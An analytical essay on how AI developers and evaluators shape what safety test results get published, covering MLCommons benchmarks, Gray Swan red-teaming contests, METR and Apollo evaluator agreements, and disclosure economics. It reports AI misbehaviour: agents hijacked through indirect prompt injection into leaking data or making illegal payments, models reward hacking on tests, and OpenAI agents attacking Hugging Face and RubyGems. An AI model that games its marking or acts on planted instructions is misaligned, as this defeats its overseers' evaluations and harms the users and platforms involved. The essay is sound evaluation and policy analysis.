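MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing practice results. This stops a developer from advertising the best of its practice runs, but it also stops an outside researcher from publishing a practice result that shows a model is unsafe. After an official test, a developer may quote the overall grade without mentioning a poor grade for a single hazard, although MLCommons shows both on its website.

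A developer that disagrees with its grade can contact MLCommons but cannot see which prompts its model failed. It is unclear whether the developer can prevent publication. The MLCommons FAQ states that results "can be published" after an official test, which leaves unclear who decides. MLCommons later announced a policy under which it aims to test as many of the systems on the market as possible, while giving developers notice and a practice test. If MLCommons applies the policy firmly, developers will find it harder to avoid a bad grade by not asking to be tested.

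Ghosh and colleagues also list penalties for developers that tune a model to the test without making it safer, or that advertise a grade for a system different from the one tested. The most severe is a permanent ban, which MLCommons may hesitate to impose because it could lose a participant and perhaps a sponsor.

### The jailbreak benchmark and plans for 2026

MLCommons has been less open about how models hold up under attack. For its draft benchmark, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, it tested 39 systems with and without attempts to get round their safeguards, and published the results under labels such as "System 1". Under attack, 35 of the systems received a lower grade, six of them by two levels. No system did better than Good.

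The grader's error rates are one reason for caution. MLCommons puts them at 17.1% for harmful answers passed as safe and 29.7% for safe answers marked as harmful, and considers them too high for important decisions. The second rate probably comes from a sample with many borderline answers, because if the grader flagged 30% of all safe answers, a perfectly safe system would score about 30%, twice the reference system's roughly 15%.

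MLCommons planned to name the systems in version 1.0, due in the first quarter of 2026. In June 2026 it still listed the benchmark as a draft and explained that it withholds names while a benchmark is in development. That rule is reasonable for an unreliable test, but it also spares developers embarrassment for as long as the benchmark remains a draft.

The consortium is moving closer to commercial certification. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It would offer developers a testing service to use before release and give buyers a simple risk label. If developers pay for the service, MLCommons will earn money from the companies whose products it grades.

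### Public red-teaming contests

A fixed list of prompts cannot show how a model responds to someone who learns from each refusal. In a trial for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model's responses and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Contests recruit many people to do the same by hand.

In an early public example, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to break chatbots from several competing developers in August 2023. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence has since run similar events with public bodies. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a late 2024 pilot with NIST in which members of the public attacked three language models. A later event, with Singapore's media regulator, looked for cultural and linguistic bias and covered nine countries.

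Gray Swan, a US company that tests AI systems and sells protection for them, now runs the largest contests. From 8 March to 6 April 2025 it ran a contest on AI agents, hosted by the UK AI Security Institute and supported by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, for example by getting an agent to reveal private data or make an illegal payment.

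That is a success rate of about 3.4%. The Decoder also gives an average of 12.7%, which must have been calculated differently, perhaps by averaging over scenarios rather than attempts. By another measure, the rates for individual models ranged from 1.5% to 6.7%, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most robust. To compare contests, a reader needs to know which measure each organiser used.

Even the rates for individual models are hard to compare. Participants in the 2025 contest competed for money (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025), so they may have stopped attacking a model once they had beaten it, or sent quick, weak attempts to some models and careful ones to others. The organisers later collected about 4,700 of the attacks into a fixed benchmark, which gives every model the same prompts. Like the filtered question sets that Phang and colleagues studied, this benchmark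 may be unfair to the models the attacks were developed against. But many of the attacks also worked on other companies' models, which should reduce this unfairness.

Gray Swan published a first summary on 9 May 2025, about a month after the contest ended, and the full paper in July. The published results named the models, but by July Anthropic had replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most secure model in the contest, with Claude 4. The companies thus faced named results mainly for models they had replaced or soon would, much as in their own exchange that summer.

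Since late 2025 Gray Swan has run a recurring contest on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads. Its partners include the British and American government institutes, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The company's first report on the contest, dated 18 March 2026 in Gray Swan's *Latest News*, covers 13 models, 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks. If it describes the first round, held in the last quarter of 2025, it was published at least 11 weeks after that round ended.

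Gray Swan wrote that no model "came out clean". Even very secure models would probably fail at least once in so many attempts. Spread evenly, 272,000 attacks come to about 21,000 per model. If each attack has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 21,000 succeeds is about 88%. The success rate and the harm from a successful attack are more useful for comparing developers than the fact that every model failed at least once.

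Sponsoring a contest also lets developers advertise their commitment to safety before they know how their models will do. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection announced that it was co-sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan contest with other leading developers and had entered its own model, Beam. It called the contest the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far. The publicity doesn't make the contest less useful, but taking part doesn't show whether a model is safe.

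### Gray Swan's own tracker

In early December 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of named models on 17 measures. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan says it pays for the public assessments itself and has editorial control over the conclusions.

One measure is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the marking instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On prompt injection, two other Google models did best. Attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against one of them, Gemini 4 Argon, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which did worst.

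Gray Swan has commercial ties to several of the companies it ranks. Its *Latest News* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform, presumably as paying customers. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, also from Gray Swan, markets tests for use before a model's release, including comparisons with competitors' models. Zico Kolter, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. Because Gray Swan pays for the tracker itself, no sponsor can withdraw the money for a particular report, but the company still has an interest in keeping its customers.

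OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places on reward hacking. Favouritism towards customers could explain this, but their models may cheat less, or the companies may have used Gray Swan's services to find and fix the problem. Nvidia developed 12 new safety tests with Gray Swan and its model still came last on prompt injection, which suggests there was no favouritism. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* counts the 12 tests among the tracker's 17 measures, while iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* presents them as a separate release. If Fakti.bg is right, Nvidia helped create most of the measures in a ranking that includes its own models.

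The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, offers a partial check with CheatBench, which also measures how often models take forbidden shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 78% for Grok, 75% for Gemini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the best result. The results of the two tests are broadly consistent for these three companies' models but may conflict for OpenAI's. The second-best model on CheatBench was Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, at 39%, so any OpenAI model in that comparison did no better. However, CheatBench may have covered older OpenAI models, and its tasks are different, so this is not good evidence that Gray Swan favoured OpenAI.

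### Does it depend on who pays whether models are named?

The examples here do not follow the pattern one might expect, in which organisers name models when they pay for a test themselves and hide the names when developers pay.

| Test | Who pays for it or supports it | Models named? |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate safety benchmark | Sponsors, including developers | Yes |
| AILuminate jailbreak draft | The same consortium | No |
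| Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest | UK institute and several developers | Yes |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Gray Swan, by its own account | Yes |
| CheatBench | Center for AI Safety | Yes |

MLCommons named the models in one benchmark but not in another, a jailbreak test, although the participants were largely the same. The obvious difference is that it considered the jailbreak test unfinished. The poor results may also have made anonymity more attractive, but they are unlikely to have been the only reason, because MLCommons has a general rule for unfinished benchmarks. Five examples are too few to rule out an effect of funding.

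Outside funding may have more influence on which models enter a test and when. MLCommons consulted developers on the choice of models and let sponsors decide whether to appear. An organisation that tests publicly available models on its own initiative does not have to offer these choices. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI ranked four leading models, tested under identical conditions, by how much it would cost an attacker to break their safeguards reliably (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). METR, which has piloted risk assessments with five developers, refuses even donations from employees of leading AI companies.

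### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best measurements of selective publication on a shared test come from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by popularity rather than safety. A user puts a question to two unnamed models and votes for the better answer, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes. A statistical formula turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

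The leaderboard allowed some developers to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of their preferred version. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identifies Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. When the researchers entered several private versions of their own on the real leaderboard, even a few entries led to large gains, and identical or nearly identical versions could receive noticeably different ratings.

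This happens because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model, and chance in the voting spreads their ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points. On average, the highest of the ten will be about 31 points above the model's true rating. A rival that enters a single copy gets no such bonus, so the published ranking favors the developer that entered ten, even though every vote is genuine.

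Some of the gain may be real improvement. By the same arithmetic, a gain of 100 points from ten versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is probably more than chance in the voting alone would produce. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the best one is ordinary product development. In 2025, the leaderboard's operators replied that all developers were welcome to submit models, and that it was not unfair if some chose to test more often than others. This answers the complaint about unequal access better than the one about chance. Scoring the chosen version only on votes cast after its release would remove much of the luck from its score.

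AILuminate's practice tests also let developers try several versions in private, but luck matters much less there. If a model breaks the rules in 2% of its answers to 12,000 independent prompts, the standard error from the choice of prompts is about 0.13 percentage points. With a reference score of 2%, the model would need a score of 1% to move from Good to Very Good, and ten attempts would not get it there by luck. A developer could still use the practice results to tune its model to the kinds of prompts and graders that MLCommons uses, which would make the grade overstate how safe the model is with other users.

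## Who takes part, who withdraws and what is left unpublished

A developer can shape what the public sees by testing several versions of a model in private, declining to take part, leaving before the end, or agreeing to a test only if it may remove information from the report. Companies rarely explain such decisions fully, but their contracts and conduct in negotiations give some evidence of their motives.

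### What developers gain

Outsiders find faults that a company has missed. In July 2025 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, worked on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two new vulnerabilities, which they at first thought attackers could not exploit. The testers then combined these with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and pose as the user on other websites. This is OpenAI's own account, from a post about stronger safeguards that counts wider adoption of AI among the benefits of such work.

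Praise from outsiders also has commercial value, as OpenAI's use of Anthropic's results in 2025 suggested. Rankings may add to that value. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades developers partly on outside testing before release. A developer that refuses all outside tests can expect a lower grade, though it is unclear how much any company cares.

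Voluntary testing is also an answer to calls for regulation. In September 2026, after AI agents had caused several security incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise within days, and the White House accord followed later that month. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would not interfere with the companies. The companies present outside evaluators as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

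This sequence suggests that the companies wanted to make binding rules look unnecessary, but alarm at the incidents would also explain it. Amodei made his promise while asking the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, which he would be unlikely to do if his only aim were to avoid interference.

### What developers risk

Companies speak most openly about the risk to trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, published in October 2026, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside one company could take its secrets to a rival. The parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The ban would protect secrets but make joint evaluation harder, because the same people could not examine two competitors in the same period and hold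 both to one standard.

Developers' fear that an outside evaluator could expose confidential information is reasonable. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. METR (2026) describes strict internal rules with six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they use codenames for it.

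The fear of losing customers is harder to document. When METR assessed four developers together in early 2026, it tried not to invite comparisons between them on capability or safety, which at least suggests that the developers would have disliked a ranking.

Legal exposure probably matters too, although the companies do not include it in their stated reasons. Findings can reach officials quickly. METR and Redwood Research investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the incident to the US Senate in September 2026. A report on an incident with an identifiable victim could also be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

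A share sale increases the legal risk in what a developer publishes or withholds, because US law allows investors to sue a company whose offering documents misstate or omit something important. On 5 November 2026 METR wrote that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in its AI development. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic was planning to go public later that month. An investor's lawyer could quote METR's sentence in a complaint. But the same law also gives a company a reason to publish bad news, since investors can sue over a risk it knew about and concealed.

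Two contract terms are consistent with a legal motive. Anthropic withholds legally privileged information from METR. OpenAI does not let Apollo Research publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Both terms also have ordinary explanations, since showing privileged documents to outsiders can end the privilege and employees can be wrong.

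### The cross-testing talks of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models again, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, published on 21 September. AzerNEWS's summary, *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, attributes the account to one person with direct knowledge of the talks. Each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have agreed not to retain the other's data. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, adds that the companies and their lawyers discussed the agreement earlier in the year.

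Testing only commercial models would have repeated a weakness of the 2025 exercise, because tests of a model already on sale come too late to affect the decision to release it.

The summaries do not define the "data" that the no-retention term covered. If it included a model's answers, the tester could not use them to train its own models. That would have addressed the kind of dispute that led Anthropic to restrict OpenAI's access in August 2025. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* attributes the restriction to a possible breach of the terms of use. If the term also covered the tester's prompts, the company under test could not save them and train its next model to pass. But a rule that protects both companies in this way could leave the public with less evidence, because a tester that has deleted its transcripts cannot show them to anyone who doubts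 its findings.

Reports conflict on how the talks ended. On 22 September, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as ongoing. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for investors, reported that the companies had quietly dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage. The Information's headline does not settle the matter, since it states only that they "neared" a deal. According to AzerNEWS, it is unclear whether they finalised the agreement before OpenAI's security incidents, which included the attack on Hugging Face and another on the software service RubyGems.

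As far as is publicly known, the companies have not signed. The incidents may have delayed the talks, or one side may have decided that the risk was too great, but no good evidence supports either explanation. A general breakdown in relations seems unlikely. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) shows that OpenAI was describing joint safety work with both competitors less than a week before news of the talks came out.

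### The right to leave without notice

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most ambitious assessment so far in which competing developers opened their internal work to the same evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on the whole group. Unlike METR's reports under some earlier agreements, it did not need the companies' approval.

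Any company could have left METR's assessment silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of its information. Suppose that eight developers join such an assessment and four have serious problems. If each of those four has an even chance of leaving, two will leave on average, and the report will cover six developers, two of them with serious problems. The proportion falls from a half to a third, although nobody has written anything false. The exact proportion matters less for METR's conclusions, which were mostly about the group rather than individual companies, but the worst case could still be missing from the report. The terms also prevent readers from knowing whether an absent company, such as Amazon or xAI, declined, left or was never invited.

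The four companies could also redact non-public information about themselves or have METR make it anonymous. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective. The companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark where. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft for information and made minor edits in response to their comments.

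METR says its need for good relations with the companies affected its decision to offer the silent exit and how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Any careful author drops weak claims, so the omissions would bias the report only if METR was more willing to keep equally weak claims that flattered the companies. There is no public evidence on whether it was.

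### Who may publish what

Later agreements divided control over the published text in quite different ways.

| Assessment in 2026 | What the evaluator may publish | Whether it may discuss redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI's monitoring system (July–August) | A broad summary, which OpenAI may redact | Not independently |
| METR, pace of AI development at Anthropic (August–October) | Its overall conclusions; Anthropic may redact any non-public information | Yes, including whether its findings depend on them |
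| METR, embedded at Anthropic (terms of October) | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic may require narrowly defined redactions | Yes, and it may publicly question them |
| SecureBio, part of an Anthropic risk report | Only what Anthropic approves | No right announced |
| Apollo, embedded at OpenAI (terms of November) | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | Yes, including how they affect its conclusions |

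The public learned least from the monitoring assessment at OpenAI. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for three weeks. OpenAI accompanied them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. The company received a 61-page report, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose redactions, so readers cannot tell whether an important finding was removed. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

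The evaluators were more open about the limits of their separate investigation of the Hugging Face incident. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the evaluators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after hearing from the company. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that, while drafting and editing, they had considered the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident.

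Changes in emphasis and tone are harder for outsiders to detect than redactions, which can leave a visible gap, because a softened sentence looks like any other.

Anthropic's terms improved within a few weeks. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports. Reuters' sources are unnamed and the companies have an interest in the matter, but Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

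On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had offices, computers and access roughly equal to those of its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, and METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what the company removed. Anthropic plans three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. This is the level held by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

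METR's report of 5 November on the pace of development at Anthropic is not a fair test of the October terms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. METR says in its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that it could publish its overall conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question.

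Apollo's terms at OpenAI go further in one respect, because they rule out some reasons for redaction. According to a passage quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". If OpenAI refuses to attest to something an employee said, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

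That rule is useful but difficult to enforce. A company that wants to hide a finding can usually point to something confidential in the evidence for it, and Apollo cannot publish that evidence to prove its case. OpenAI also controls much of what Apollo sees. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI has promised not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable.

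Employees may be cautious with evaluators even if OpenAI selects them fairly. In October 2026 the company dismissed three employees who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, colleagues who accept Balesni and Korbak's account have a reason to tell evaluators less, and a contract about publication cannot help evaluators publish information they never received.

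OpenAI's other agreements from November also vary in how much will be published. Transluce, which will review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, may not publish results about internal-only models. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and publish some findings as the work goes on. Both agreements can make models safer while giving outsiders little evidence for judging the company.

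### What evaluators want

METR reported in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, so it has little need for developers' money. But it depends on developers for access to unreleased models, internal records and staff, which donors cannot provide. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "explicitly or implicitly", that such privileged access involves a trade-off.

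Newer evaluators have more to lose. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after its current review. It also told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. A trial period makes sense when a company shares sensitive information, but it also means that a new evaluator writes its first report knowing that the company under review will decide its future access.

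Money and careers also tie evaluators to developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still lacks a viable way to pay for this work. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which now assesses it, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Researchers also move between developers and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. An evaluator who might later want a job at a developer has a reason not to offend it, although it is hard to know how often this affects a report.

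Some incentives instead encourage evaluators to report danger. Donors who worry about AI may be more willing to support an organisation that finds dangers, and an alarming report attracts more attention than a reassuring one. METR's November report does not appear to be an example. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

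METR has also criticised companies on which it depends. In May 2026 it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the automation of AI research. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, and objected to the size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. Anthropic gave METR broader access three months later, so the open criticism did not end the relationship.

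Evaluators may now have more bargaining power than they did at the start of 2026. By September leading developers had publicly promised to use them, although NPR that month described a "lopsided power dynamic" in which evaluators work without uniform rules. Credible evaluators are also few, and METR has had trouble hiring enough researchers. A developer that drives away one of the best-known evaluators would have to explain why and might struggle to find a replacement. This could be one reason Anthropic offered METR better terms in October, although press reports about the negotiations may have mattered as much.

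### The government report of 2024

Government evaluators have different reasons to withhold findings. WIRED reported in August 2025 that NIST had never published a report on a red-teaming exercise held in October 2024 at a computer security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Over two days, a few dozen researchers attacked AI systems from several companies, including Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's avatar generator. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave and exposed gaps in NIST's own guidance for testing AI.

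People familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST held back this report and several other documents on AI because it feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration. If they are right, NIST acted for political reasons and not under pressure from the companies, whose representatives took part in the exercise. Public funding frees an evaluator from commercial interests but does not guarantee that it will publish its results.

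### Telling trade secrets from bad news

McCandlish's defence of the November redactions is the fullest case for secrecy that a developer has made. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he conceded that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an exact account of what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that concerned METR. The argument is strong for some kinds of information, such as training methods, even if one does not care about Anthropic's profits.

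The counterargument is that the same facts are often both secret and alarming. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks in METR's November report, the obstacles that might stop progress from accelerating further. That analysis would interest both rivals and anyone trying to work out how much time there is to prepare. The three former OpenAI employees argue that OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators make it easy for the company to hide things.

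Readers can judge an omission partly by whether the evaluator is allowed to say that something is missing and whether its conclusions depend on it. METR could do this in its November report, but METR and Redwood could not do so independently after the monitoring assessment at OpenAI. The kind of information removed also matters. A company that removes a count of how often a model deceived its users owes readers a better explanation than one that removes a training method, because a training method is valuable to a competitor and the count usually is not.

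Short descriptions of what a company has removed can help readers judge a redacted report. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in an online comment. They covered details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with the company. Sato said none affected the conclusions. Readers still have to trust Sato, but the claim is specific enough that someone with access to the documents could contradict it.

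An evaluator who has read both the full and the public version of a company's report can say whether the cuts make it misleading. METR has done this several times for Anthropic. For a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude models, METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts and commented on the redactions and the argument. METR (2026) did similar work on a later report about Claude Opus 4.6. METR had also read the private version of the August report when it found in November that the report understated the acceleration.

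Readers can sometimes compare figures themselves. In a document on its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7 times the earlier rate, while METR's estimate by the same index was 1.9. According to METR, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), its estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The gap is small beside METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 for that estimate, and it does not suggest that Anthropic chose a misleading figure. But a reader with only the public data would have slightly underestimated the pace.

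If a company can block an awkward finding and does not, its redactions are less likely to be meant mainly to hide bad news. METR's main finding about Anthropic was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. But METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, so the finding's publication is little help in judging why Anthropic redacted the evidence behind it.

The redactions in the November report may be easier to judge later, because most technical secrets in AI lose their value once competitors have caught up or the company has replaced the model. If Anthropic releases the missing evidence when it no longer helps a rival, readers will be able to judge whether the redactions were justified. Trade secrecy will no longer explain the omissions if Anthropic keeps withholding evidence that competitors have already published themselves.

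## What economic theory predicts when rivals report on one another

When a developer leaves a result out of a report, readers have to guess what it was. Economists have studied this problem with mathematical models of sellers who know more than their customers. These models were built for salesmen, drug companies and credit rating agencies, so they show which incentives can arise and under what conditions, but not how strong those incentives are among AI developers.

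### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller who cannot lie but can stay silent. Suppose the seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same logic, "at least six" must mean exactly six. The buyer assumes the worst quality that fits the seller's statement, so the seller does best to disclose everything. This holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the customer again.

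The same reasoning applies to test scores. For example, four developers might have private scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, and readers might know the four numbers but not which developer has which. If all four stay silent, readers expect 60 from each, so the developer with 90 gains by publishing. Readers then expect 50 from each of the other three, so the developer with 70 publishes too. That lowers the expectation to 40, so the developer with 50 publishes as well. Only the developer with 30 stays silent, and readers can infer its score.

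Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman with many pieces of data. The proof assumes that the buyer can check even the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows, which readers of AI safety reports usually cannot do. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic listed its tests in advance in 2025, so a missing result could mean a bad score or a test that nobody ran.

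*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) represents this doubt as a probability that the sender has any information. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and readers see a 50% chance that the developer ran the test. If the developer publishes nothing, either it ran no test, in which case readers expect a score of 50, or it is hiding a low score. A developer publishes only if its score is higher than readers' average over these two cases, which works out at about 41. A developer with a lower score can hide it, and readers will treat it as if it had scored 41. If readers were 90% sure that the test had taken place, the break-even score would fall to about 24. Announcing a test before running it should therefore lead developers to publish more bad results, even if nothing else changes.

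Publication can also harm a developer, for example by revealing a trade secret. Suppose readers know that the test took place, and the harm from publishing is equivalent to losing 10 points. Developers that score below 20 then stay silent. Readers expect a silent developer to have scored 10, so a developer that scored exactly 20 ends up with 10 whether it publishes or not. Readers can't distinguish a developer that scored 19 and only wants to protect a secret from one that scored 2.

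Limited attention is another obstacle. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only a limited number of results, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a developer runs 40 independent tests with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publishes the best ten, the published scores will average about 87, although all 40 average 50. Readers can allow for this if they know there were 40 tests, but they will badly overrate the model if they think there were only ten.

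Grossman argues that when quality is too hard to describe or verify, the seller can instead guarantee against an event that anyone can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers can then treat the refusal of a full guarantee as a bad sign. An AI developer could promise to compensate customers if an attacker extracts their data from its agent. This would work less well for the large-scale dangers that many safety evaluations address, since no company could cover the losses from a catastrophe.

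### When a rival can supply the missing result

Milgrom and Roberts (1986) argue in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a sceptical, well-informed reader may not need competing informants. Competition is more useful to a reader who takes reports at face value, but it is not generally enough unless the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed. If developer A's model has a serious flaw, developer B wants the public to know, and if the model is sound, A does, so one of them has a reason to prove the truth in either case.

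A developer loses the incentive to report a flaw in a rival's model when its own model has the same flaw. If one type of jailbreak works on every company's model, publishing it may win nobody any customers and may bring regulation on all of them. Cross-evaluation is therefore more promising for flaws specific to one developer than for flaws the whole industry shares.

It also matters whether each company can test the other's product. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example with two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of working for a given patient. Half of the patients always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy only if the chance of success is above 50%. Each company chooses whether to reveal which patients its own drug works for. The table gives the share of all patients who buy from company 1 and company 2, in that order.

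| | Company 2 silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 silent | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

If both stay silent, the cautious patients buy nothing and the companies share the rest. If only company 2 reveals, it sells to the 20% of patients for whom its drug works. Company 1 gets the less cautious half of the remaining 80%, who prefer an unknown drug to one they know will fail. Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so both stay silent, although each would sell more if both revealed.

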